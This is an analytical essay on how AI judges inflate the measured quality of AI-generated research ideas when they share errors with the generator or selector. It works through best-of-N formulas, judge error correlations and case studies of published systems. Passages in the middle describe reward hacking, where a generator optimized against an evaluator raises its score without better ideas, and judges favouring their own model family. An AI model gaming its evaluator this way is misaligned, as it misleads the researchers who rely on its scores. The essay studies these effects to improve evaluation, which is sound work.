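# Circularity in ranking AI-generated research ideas with AI judges

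## How AI systems generate, select and score research ideas

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write research proposals. Given a topic and a few recent papers, a model returns a research question, a method and a plan of experiments. Research groups have built many systems that do this, and these systems can produce far more ideas than anyone could pursue. Developers therefore need to select the promising ideas and then show that the selected ideas are good. Language models often do both jobs. If the same model does both, a high final score may show little more than that the model graded the same text the same way twice. Such an evaluation is circular, meaning that the source of the reported quality scores shares its errors with the system that wrote the ideas, the step that selected them, or the reward used to train the model that wrote them.

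An AI-generated idea is a piece of text, anywhere from an abstract to a few pages long. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reproduces one titled "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting". Language models are often overconfident in a single answer, so the idea is to tell the model to imagine itself as several experts who contradict one another, collect an answer and a confidence score from each, and estimate the uncertainty from the spread. A short plan then lists the methods to compare it with and the error measures to use. In biomedicine an idea can be much narrower. Co-Scientist, a Google system described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), proposed trying a compound called KIRA6 against acute myeloid leukemia. At this stage nobody has run the experiment, so a judge can rely only on the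 wording and its own background knowledge.

Systems produce many candidates because each one takes little computation and most are poor. Si and colleagues expected only a small fraction of their model's ideas to be any good, so they generated a large pool and hoped a ranking step would find the good ones. The simplest method, best-of-N selection, generates N candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. More elaborate systems revise candidates in sequence or branch out from the best ones. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues survey these methods in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) and note that searching a larger space gives correct ideas only if the evaluation signal is strong.

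Human experts could provide that signal, but they are expensive. Si and colleagues paid $25 per review, and a review took about 32 minutes on average. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) studied proposals for limited time on neutron instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They estimated that a human review of one proposal costs $54.90, assuming it takes an hour of a professor's time. Their AI judge compared two proposals for $0.0046. For reviews of whole papers, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that the cheapest AI reviewer in its comparison costs under two cents per review and the next cheapest about fifty cents. Human reviewers also often disagree with each other. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, cites a correlation of only about 0.41 between them, though it still ranks expert evaluation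 as the most credible and treats AI judges as imperfect proxies.

### Roles and judging formats

All of these systems involve a generator, a selector and a final evaluator, and much of the confusion about the systems comes from conflating these roles. Suppose a system writes 100 ideas for catching errors in medical records. The generator is the model, or the system built on it, that writes the 100 ideas. The selector cuts them to five, and can be an AI judge (a language model asked to score or compare ideas), a person, or a test such as a small pilot experiment. The final evaluator produces the figure that the developers publish, such as "average quality 7.8 out of 10". The same model can fill all three roles.

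In pointwise judging, the judge sees one idea at a time. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) includes a judge prompt for giving each idea separate scores from 1 to 10 on validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. A pointwise judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the idea is novel enough for a leading conference.

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two ideas and picks the better one. Language models sometimes favor whichever text comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, ran their judges three times in each order and took the majority of the six verdicts.

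Ranking N ideas by comparing every possible pair takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten ideas and 19,900 for two hundred. At the Oak Ridge price, ranking two hundred ideas this way would cost about $92, and ranking four thousand would take nearly eight million comparisons and cost about $37,000. A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, needs far fewer comparisons. Each winner gets a point, and each round pairs ideas that have similar scores so far. If A beats B and C beats D in the first round, A meets C and B meets D in the second. Five rounds for two hundred ideas take 500 comparisons.

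Elo ratings also come from chess. Each idea has a rating, and the winner of a match takes points from the loser, more if the result was unexpected. Two ideas that both start at 1200, the starting value in Co-Scientist, might have ratings of 1216 and 1184 after one match. On the usual chess scale, the expected score of A against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings and a tie counts as half a win. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rated idea-writing systems in a similar way, using over 6,000 blind comparisons by 105 computer scientists. One model was rated 1099.5 on its own and 1276.5 inside an agent framework, which gives the framework's ideas an expected score of about 73% against those the model wrote alone.

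The Elo formula is the same whoever decides the matches. In Ideation Arena, researchers decided them, so a rating summarizes expert opinion. In Co-Scientist, Google's language model Gemini writes the hypotheses and also decides the matches, through comparisons or simulated debates. Gottweis and colleagues caution that their Elo metric is "not based on independent ground truth".

### A worked example from 2024

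The ideation agent of Si and colleagues is a useful example because its steps are simple and the researchers checked several of them separately. It is old for the field, and its model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has long been superseded.

The agent worked on seven topics, all about prompting, or how to word instructions to language models. For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved up to 120 papers from a database and ranked them by relevance and interest. It then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic. Each prompt included worked examples and the titles of earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas. About half the prompts also included ten of the retrieved papers.

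The instruction did not work very well. To find duplicates, the researchers used a small separate model to turn each idea into a vector of numbers, then discarded ideas whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. Roughly 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or about 5%, remained. Even that filter was lenient enough that "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", with a similarity of 0.77, counted as different ideas.

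Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals, which averaged almost 1,200 words in the final study. Checks for novelty and feasibility removed only about 1% of them, so selection depended mainly on a five-round Swiss tournament. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged every match. Each proposal finished with a score between 0 and 5, and the top-ranked proposals went forward.

Si and colleagues first tested this ranker on human work. They took 1,200 submissions about language models to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, rewrote them in the proposal format and paired accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Claude 3 Opus, 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for random guessing. They used the same papers to choose the number of rounds, and settled on five because the ten top-ranked papers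 then had an average review score 1.73 points above the ten lowest, the widest gap of the six settings tried.

This is decent evidence that the model could rank conference papers, but weaker evidence that it could rank its own ideas. Researchers who submit a conference paper have usually run the experiments and know what worked, and their choice of method reflects some of that knowledge even after the results are removed from the text. ICLR had also published its 2024 decisions before Anthropic released the model, so some of them may have been in its training data. A more serious problem is that people wrote the ICLR papers, so if Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to write a certain kind of proposal and also to overrate proposals of that kind, the test is unlikely to reveal it.

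Si and colleagues later tested the ranker more directly. From the human and AI ideas in their study, they took the quarter that expert reviewers had scored highest and the quarter scored lowest, and checked whether the ranker could tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy was 53.3%. The fall from 71.4% somewhat overstates the problem because the two tests differ and the reviewers' scores were a much noisier target. One half of the reviewers agreed with the other half only 56.1% of the time. Many of the AI ideas had also already won the tournament, which left less difference to detect.

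Sternlicht and colleagues have since studied the gap between human and generated ideas under tighter control. They compared ICLR 2026 submissions whose reviewers agreed that the work was novel with human papers that reviewers had called unoriginal, and then with ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six AI judges were less accurate and more erratic at pairwise comparison when the alternatives were generated ideas, but their pointwise accuracy stayed level or rose. A judge's accuracy on human papers is therefore not a reliable guide to its accuracy on generated ideas, which may be higher or lower. The labels for the generated ideas rest on the assumption that a plain prompt to a year-old model yields less novelty than a top conference paper. A computer science professor who checked 30 pairs blind, most of which the strongest judge had got wrong, chose the human idea every time.

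### Where the loop closes

In the 2024 study one model was both generator and selector, yet the study was not fully circular, because people did the final scoring. Si and colleagues recruited 79 researchers, who wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from a machine. A language model had first rewritten every idea in a common style so that the prose would not give the source away. The study also included a set of AI ideas that the first author had picked by hand. Only 17 of those 49 matched the ranker's choices, and the reviewers tended to score the hand-picked set higher. Whatever Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weaknesses as a ranker, they could affect which ideas reached the reviewers but not the scores the reviewers gave. (A follow-up had researchers carry out the ideas as well.)

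The same pipeline could keep the 4,000 seeds, the filter and the tournament but have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of the 79 researchers, score the winners from 1 to 10. Suppose the model writes many proposals that borrow a metaphor from physics, and overrates them. These proposals would rise to the top of the tournament, because the same model judges the matches, and would then get high final scores for the same reason. The winners would score higher than a random draw from the pool, and a paper could report the difference as the benefit of the ranking step. Some of that benefit might be real, but the scores alone could not show how much of it came from shared error, meaning the part of two judgments' errors that goes in the same direction on the same idea.

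Using an AI judge to select ideas does not make an evaluation circular if its picks then go to blind reviewers or into a laboratory. A bad selector wastes money on weak ideas, and the results will show it. Co-Scientist's developers passed its 30 top-ranked drug candidates to oncologists, who chose some for tests on cancer cells. How the cells respond to a drug does not depend on how Gemini rated the hypothesis. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) likewise concludes that model predictions can already help decide which ideas to test first but cannot yet replace the tests.

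### Degrees of overlap

Some studies still use one model in every role. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, used a small Qwen model from Alibaba as both generator and judge. By that model's scores, picking from the raw ideas produced no strong proposals, while having the model rewrite some of them produced 22 to 24 per run. Zhang describes these scores as a proxy and had models from other families re-score a blinded sample of 72 ideas. The broad advantage of rewriting held up, but the ranking of individual ideas among the rewriting strategies changed with the judge, so these finer differences are much less trustworthy than the overall advantage of rewriting.

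Using a different model from the same developer reduces the overlap but does not remove it, because such models often share training data and methods. *Re-Search* (2026) treats OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B as one family for this reason and recalculates its results without the same-family judge. Each judge in that study rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did.

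Two unrelated models can still use the same rubric, the written list of qualities to reward. Co-Scientist turns a scientist's goal into criteria such as novelty and feasibility, then applies them in its tournament, its self-improvement and its automatic evaluation. Any outside model scoring by the same rubric would also leave out whatever the rubric omits. If the rubric omits cost, an unaffordable experiment can win the tournament and also do well in the final scoring.

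Shared training data is a less visible source of circularity. Developers train on much the same public papers and web text, so models from rival companies may have learned similar ideas of what good research sounds like. *Priced Guidance* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as judge because it was not one of the generators. This prevents a model from grading its own output, but it doesn't rule out habits learned from common sources. Its judge has less room for taste than most, since it checks whether an idea matches a summary of a real target paper. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that published expert judgments are also liable to end up in the training data of later judges, which could then look accurate on those judgments without being any better at assessing new ideas.

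The overlap can also begin in training, before the generator writes any ideas. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated ideas, proposes using its automatic evaluator as a reward for reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts a model toward outputs that score well. This repeatedly adjusts the generator to raise its score from one evaluator. Some of the rise may come from better ideas and some from reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Testing the trained generator with the same evaluator cannot distinguish the two, even if a person selects the ideas before they are scored.

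## Why selecting and scoring with the same judge inflates the result

A simple statistical model shows how much of a reported gain can come from shared error. In the model, a judge's score for an idea is the idea's true quality plus the judge's error. An idea can rank first because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the top idea in a large pool is usually there for both reasons.

### The inflation formula

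The selector scores N ideas and picks the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). An idea's score is q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the selector's error. Across the pool, quality has standard deviation σq and the error has standard deviation σe. Assume that q and e are independent and normally distributed, and that e averages zero. Independence means that the selector is no more likely to overrate a good idea than a bad one.

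Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(σq² + σe²). Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for m. The winner's score is therefore, on average, m√(σq² + σe²) above the mean of the pool.

Part of that lead is quality and the rest is error. With normal variables the two divide the lead in proportion to their variances, a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use. The winner's expected advantage in quality is therefore

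true gain = m × σq² / √(σq² + σe²)

and its expected error is

expected error = m × σe² / √(σq² + σe²).

Now a final evaluator scores the winner and compares it with an average idea from the pool. Suppose its errors have the same standard deviation as the selector's, are also normal and independent of quality, and have a correlation of r with the selector's errors. If the selector overrates an idea by one point, the final evaluator overrates it by r points on average. The measured gain is the true gain plus r times the winner's expected error, which gives

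measured gain / true gain = 1 + r × σe²/σq².

Suppose N = 100 and σq = σe = 1. The winner's score is about 3.55 above the mean, of which 1.77 is quality and 1.77 is error. The true gain from selection is therefore 1.77, whichever evaluator scores the winner. The measured gain averages 1.77 if the final evaluator's errors are unrelated to the selecting judge's (r = 0), 2.66 at r = 0.5, and 3.55, twice the true gain, at r = 1.

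With this judge, the reported gain is twice the true gain for any number of candidates N, so the absolute error grows with N. With ten candidates, the true gain is 1.09 and the reported gain is 2.18. Going from ten to a hundred adds 0.68 to the true gain and 1.37 to the reported one, so a chart of judge scores against the number of candidates makes extra search look twice as productive as it is.

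Setting σe equal to σq may understate the judge's error. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better replies than others. Choosing among ideas on one topic is like choosing among replies to one prompt, so the lower figure applies. In the model above, the square of this correlation is the share of the score's variance that reflects quality. A correlation of 0.27 makes that share about 7%, which puts σe²/σq² near 13. If all of that error were stable, about 93% of the winner's lead would be error that the same judge would repeat.

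The model also predicts that such a judge would capture 27% of the improvement available from perfect selection, but GPT-5 captured 21%. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since GPT-5 gave two replies to the same prompt identical scores about two-thirds of the time. These replies are not research ideas, and the reference scores contain errors that my calculation attributes to the judge.

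The judging format also matters. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two replies directly instead of scoring each alone, the share it captured rose from 21% to 61%, though the direct comparison was an easier test. For research agents, *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges are less reliable at picking the best of several candidates than at judging a single pair.

The other assumptions can also fail. If the judge greatly overrates a few ideas, the winner of a large pool will probably be one of them, and the true gain can shrink as N grows. The judge may also underrate the best ideas because they are unfamiliar. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and error, the true gain in the illustration drops from 1.77 to 1.25.

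### Noise, stable bias and optimization

Some of a judge's error is run-to-run noise, as when the same model gives an idea 7 on one run and 8 on the next. Noise alone is enough to make winners worse, on average, than their scores suggest. If three projects are all worth zero and each is estimated with an unbiased error of standard deviation one, the highest estimate will average 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this effect in business decisions.

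Fresh scoring removes this part of the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The questions had known answers, so the noise came from the small number of questions, not from a judge's preferences. The final score overstated accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for research ideas is to discard the tournament scores and have the judge score the winners again.

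Scoring again does not remove stable bias, the error that a model repeats every time it sees the same idea. Suppose half of the error variance in the illustration is noise and half is stable. A fresh run of the same judge then has r = 0.5 and estimates the gain at 2.66, when the true gain is 1.77. Averaging a hundred fresh runs gives a steadier estimate, but it is still 2.66. Averaging many runs before selection improves the choice and raises the true gain to 2.05, but the same judge then estimates it at 3.07, which is again 1.5 times the true value. Low variation across repeated runs is evidence that a judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate.

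Best-of-N selection leaves the pool of generated ideas unchanged, but optimizing against the judge, through training or repeated rewriting, can fill the pool with ideas that the judge overrates. The judge's average error then rises above zero, so even a randomly chosen idea gets an inflated score on average. If the same judge scores ideas before and after optimization, the difference in average score is the change in average quality plus the change in the judge's average error.

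Gao and colleagues studied this with reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and supply the score that another model learns to maximize. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. For best-of-N selection, the gold gain followed the formula

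gold gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the generator's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so N = 100 gives d ≈ 1.9.) The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

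Normal, independent errors cannot produce that fall, because under those assumptions a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. The experiment used GPT-3-era models and a gold standard that was itself a model, so its constants are weak evidence about current idea generators. The rise and fall has appeared elsewhere, including in best-of-N selection on math problems in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

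Later theory shows that true reward can fall as search effort increases, but does not have to. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-N and some related methods, true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for steady improvement. Where reward rises and then falls, the single peak makes it possible to choose a good N, provided some true quality scores are available to locate it.

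Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human preference data to the picture. In their model, the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted divergence from the original generator, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, more optimization cannot raise the ceiling. More data can, but slowly: ignoring constants, doubling the ceiling takes M from 100 to 100 million. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A general-purpose model prompted to judge ideas has no neat equivalent of M, so the bound does not transfer directly. It does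 suggest that searching harder against a judge is a poor substitute for more evidence about which ideas are good.

### Which comparisons each bias distorts

A judge's bias can distort a comparison between human and AI ideas without changing how the judge ranks AI ideas against each other. Suppose a judge adds 0.8 points to anything that reads like AI text. When it ranks ideas from a single generator, every idea gets the same bonus and the order does not change. But if human ideas should average 6.0 and AI ideas 5.5, the judge will give them averages of 6.0 and 6.3, putting the AI ideas ahead.

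A judge that favors models from its own family distorts comparisons with models from other families. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from question answering. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. This bias would mostly cancel in a comparison between two Qwen-based systems. It would affect the result if the judge selected from ideas written by several models, because it would be more likely to pick Qwen's.

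Selecting the best ideas from one system but not from its baseline distorts comparisons with both people and other models. Suppose two generators are identical, but the judge picks the best of 100 ideas from one, while a single idea is drawn at random from the other. With the numbers from the earlier illustration, an independent evaluator would report a difference of 1.77, and the original judge would report 3.55. The 1.77 is a real benefit of selection, but attributing it to a better generator would be wrong even if the final evaluator were perfect.

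Giving both systems the same selection step solves this only if the judge's errors are equally large for both. Suppose σe is 1 for system A and 2 for system B, and their ideas are otherwise equally good. After best-of-100 selection, A's winner has a true gain of 1.77 and B's has 1.12. The same judge would score the winners at 3.55 and 5.61, ranking B higher because its errors on B's ideas are larger.

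### How strongly different models' errors correlate

Using a different model as the final evaluator reduces inflation only as far as it reduces r. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company.

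Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to rating ideas because it has no definite right answer. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because any mistake in a human rating makes all the models appear to err in the same direction.

More recent studies find that the correlation between judges' errors varies widely. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language-inference questions that 100 people had labeled, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which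 come from three rival companies.

The table puts these correlations into the earlier illustration, where the true gain is 1.77 and all judges have equally large errors.

| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 2.15 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.46 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three frontier models from rival companies | 0.56 | 2.77 |
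| Kim and colleagues | Twenty models rating résumés | about 0.65 | 2.93 |

None of these studies used research ideas, so the right value of r for idea judging is uncertain. Most of them also recorded only whether a judge was right or wrong, which tends to understate the correlation between underlying scores. Mislabeled test questions raise the estimate, especially for accurate judges, because judges that answer such a question correctly are all marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed the result for their open-weight judges, but those judges were already wrong over a third of the time.

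A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli calculates that nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 carry about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Panels help even less with circular evaluation, because if every judge's errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the selector's, averaging their scores reduces noise but leaves the expected inflation at 39%, the same as with one judge.

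A weaker judge may be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. But the open-weight judges were much less accurate, and their larger errors offset some of the benefit. The inflation depends on the correlation r multiplied by the standard deviations of both judges' errors, so a correlation of 0.07 with one judge's errors three times as large inflates the result as much as a correlation of 0.21 would. A noisier evaluator also has to score more ideas to give a precise average.

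### Is AI judging circular by construction?

So far, circularity has been a matter of degree, measured by r. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a language model's verdict on another model's output is circular by construction, however good the judge is. They use "semantic laundering" to mean that a poorly supported statement gains credibility by passing through a trusted part of a system, without any new observation or validated rule of inference. For example, suppose a generator proposes that a new prompting method will reduce errors, and a judge replies that it probably will. The system then files the reply as evidence, although nobody has tested the method.

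Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem assumes that such a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable statements, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets model-written statements affect how much confidence it assigns to a claim. If a second language model is wrapped in a tool and asked about the first model's claim, its answer counts as an observation and raises the claim's status, although both are generated statements of the same kind. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that neither a stronger judge nor better calibration can fix this, because a language model only produces more statements.

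Romanchuk and Bondar are right that a score of 8 out of 10 is not an experimental result, and that a second model's agreement does not turn it into one. Their theorem is less powerful than it sounds, because once a system accepts generated text as observation, it follows almost immediately that generated text can support generated text. They acknowledge that the result applies only to systems that meet their assumptions, and that labeling model outputs as generated and excluding them from the observations would prevent the problem.

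The claim about calibration is harder to defend, because people can measure a judge's reliability without relying on the judge. Suppose researchers carry out a set of ideas and find that the judge had approved 70% of those that worked and 30% of those that failed. If one new idea in five works, the judge's approval raises the probability that an idea will work from 20% to about 37%. Doctors use imperfect medical tests in the same way. The judge's verdict is still generated text, but error rates measured by experiment make it informative. Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against trusted answers for this reason.

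Such a check is useful only to the extent that it resembles the judge's actual task. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less accurate on the study's own ideas than on conference papers. Optimization reduces the resemblance over time because, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) observes, an optimizer exploits the places where the judge and the real task diverge. It is also hard to reduce the amount of outside evidence needed. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the required ground-truth data by more than half.

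## Who does the judging in published idea-generation systems

Several prominent systems use the same model to write ideas, help choose among them and produce the main reported score. Their developers usually also ran a check that did not depend on that model, but these checks were smaller and tended to give less impressive results.

The systems from 2024 varied in who did the judging. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that experts rated the ideas from SciMON, which revises its ideas to make them more novel. The experts judged separately whether a revision had changed the wording and whether it had made the idea more novel. *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how ResearchAgent refines its ideas through criticism from AI reviewers. The paper's own tournament is modeled partly on Idea Arena,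 a pairwise format from the developers of Chain of Ideas. The first AI Scientist combined idea generation, experiments, writing and automated review in one pipeline, so its reviewer had experimental results to read and therefore more evidence than a reviewer given only an idea. A 2025 version added literature search to the idea stage, and *Nature* published an account of the project in 2026.

The table compares six systems with contrasting designs. The newest, *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to borrow solutions from other fields. Scideator (Zhang and colleagues) is an interactive tool, so its users do the choosing.

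| System | Generator | Selector | Final evaluator for the headline result | Overlap | Other checks | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' agent (2024, history) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 researchers | Generator and selector only | Hand-picked set of AI ideas | AI ideas rated more novel than human ones |
| MotivGraph-SoIQ, Lei and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | "Mentor" agent, apparently the same model | DeepSeek-V3 | Same model | Small manual evaluation; a fine-tuned Qwen reviewer | 38 Elo points above the best rival system |
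| Co-Scientist, Gottweis and colleagues | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | Same family, same tournament | Experts on 11 goals; four AI judges; laboratory tests | Elo ratings rise with computation and pass those of experts' guesses |
| Scideator, in Zhang and colleagues | Language model | The user | 22 researchers | None in the user study | None needed for this claim | Median creativity-support score of 70.5, against 61.0 for another tool |
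| Zhang's budgeted refinement (2026) | Small Qwen model | Same model | Same model | Same model | Other model families re-scored 72 ideas | 22 to 24 strong proposals per run, against none |
| IdeaScientist, Liu and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3.6-27B with extra training | Reviewer agent on Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Same base model, which also scored the training reward | Two annotators on 50 papers; four other AI judges | 14.0 points above the best open-source rival |

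This selection is deliberate, so it gives no estimate of how common each arrangement is. Overlap between the roles shows only that inflation is possible. Its size depends on how much error the roles share, which a list of model names cannot show.

### Model and human ratings of MotivGraph-SoIQ

Lei and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to extract problems, challenges and solutions from 8,625 machine-learning papers and link them in a graph. A "researcher" agent searches the graph and proposes an idea. A "mentor" agent questions the idea's novelty, feasibility and reasoning, then accepts or rejects it.

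MotivGraph-SoIQ took 100 topics from ICLR 2025 papers and ran a Swiss tournament between its own system, five others, and the ideas from the papers themselves. DeepSeek-V3 judged the matches. It had also extracted the papers' ideas and written those of every system except CycleResearcher, which has its own trained model. Human judges then repeated the comparison on a smaller sample.

| Entrant | Elo, DeepSeek-V3 judging | Elo, people judging |
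|---|---|---|
| MotivGraph-SoIQ | 1064 | 1029 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 1026 | 1009 |
| ResearchAgent | 1005 | 1002 |
| Si and colleagues' agent | 1003 | 1016 |
| Real papers | 1001 | 1066 |
| SciPIP | 1000 | 991 |
| CycleResearcher | 897 | 979 |

MotivGraph-SoIQ beat the other systems with both kinds of judge, but its lead over the best of them fell from 38 points to 13. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to expected scores of 55% and 52%. Some of the fall may be due to the smaller evaluation, since ratings start out equal and tend to spread apart as matches accumulate. The gap between the top and bottom entrants also shrank, from 167 points to 87.

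The real papers came fifth of seven when DeepSeek-V3 judged and first when people did. A bias toward its own output could explain the difference, but the problem persisted with a judge from another model family. Lei and colleagues also scored the ideas with a small Qwen model that they had trained on ICLR reviews. It gave MotivGraph-SoIQ 8.39 for novelty and the real papers 6.97, while people gave them 6.45 and 7.08. The people may have recognized some of the published work, which would have helped the real papers.

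MotivGraph-SoIQ's lead over rival systems is also smaller in the direct human scores. It beat the next best system on novelty by 0.78 points in the Qwen reviewer's scores, but by only 0.05 in the human ones. The paper's introduction reports a 7.98% gain in human-rated novelty, but the difference between the two human scores, 6.40 and 6.45, is less than 1%.

The AI reviewer did not always exaggerate. When Lei and colleagues replaced the graph with the text of the underlying papers, the AI reviewer's score for the ideas' motivation fell only from 8.70 to 8.68, while the human score fell from 6.70 to 5.70. Removing the mentor agent also lowered the human novelty score, from 6.45 to 5.70. The system's parts may therefore be useful, even though its tournament rating measures their usefulness poorly.

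### What Co-Scientist's rising ratings mean

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament while it is still writing new ones. Some agents generate hypotheses, others criticize and rank them, and the system passes the patterns behind wins and losses to the agents that write and revise the next hypotheses. All of these agents run on Gemini.

Gottweis and colleagues tracked this process for 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. For each goal, they split the hypotheses into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest, and recorded each group's highest rating and the average rating of its top ten hypotheses. Both figures rose over time when averaged across the goals.

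The rise shows that Gemini judged the later hypotheses better than the earlier ones. The groups were the same size, so the rise was not due to later groups containing more hypotheses.

The rising Elo ratings are much stronger evidence that Gemini came to prefer the hypotheses than that the hypotheses became more likely to be true. If Gemini favored hypotheses that mention more molecular pathways, for example, those with few would lose, the feedback would encourage the writing agents to add some, and ratings would rise whether or not the additions were relevant. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not optimize the Elo rating directly, but they attribute the rise to these feedback loops.

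Elo ratings are also relative. Winners take their points from losers, so the average stays at the starting value however good or bad the pool is. A rating of 1400 on one research goal is not comparable with 1400 on another, because the opponents were different.

The ratings also support a bolder claim, that Co-Scientist outperforms experts. Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult research goals and their own best guesses at the answers. Gottweis and colleagues entered these guesses in the tournament with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the outputs of other models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Co-Scientist's ratings eventually exceeded all the others. A bias toward AI-written text, or toward Gemini's text in particular, would distort this comparison. The later expert evaluation did not test the comparison, because the experts rated only AI outputs, not their own guesses.

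In that evaluation, the experts ranked outputs from four AI systems on 11 of the goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. The ranks 1 to 4 average 2.5, so if there were no ties, the other three systems averaged about 2.55. Random rankings of 11 goals would typically put a system's average about 0.34 away from 2.5, so a difference of 0.14 is well within the range expected by chance. Co-Scientist also received the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

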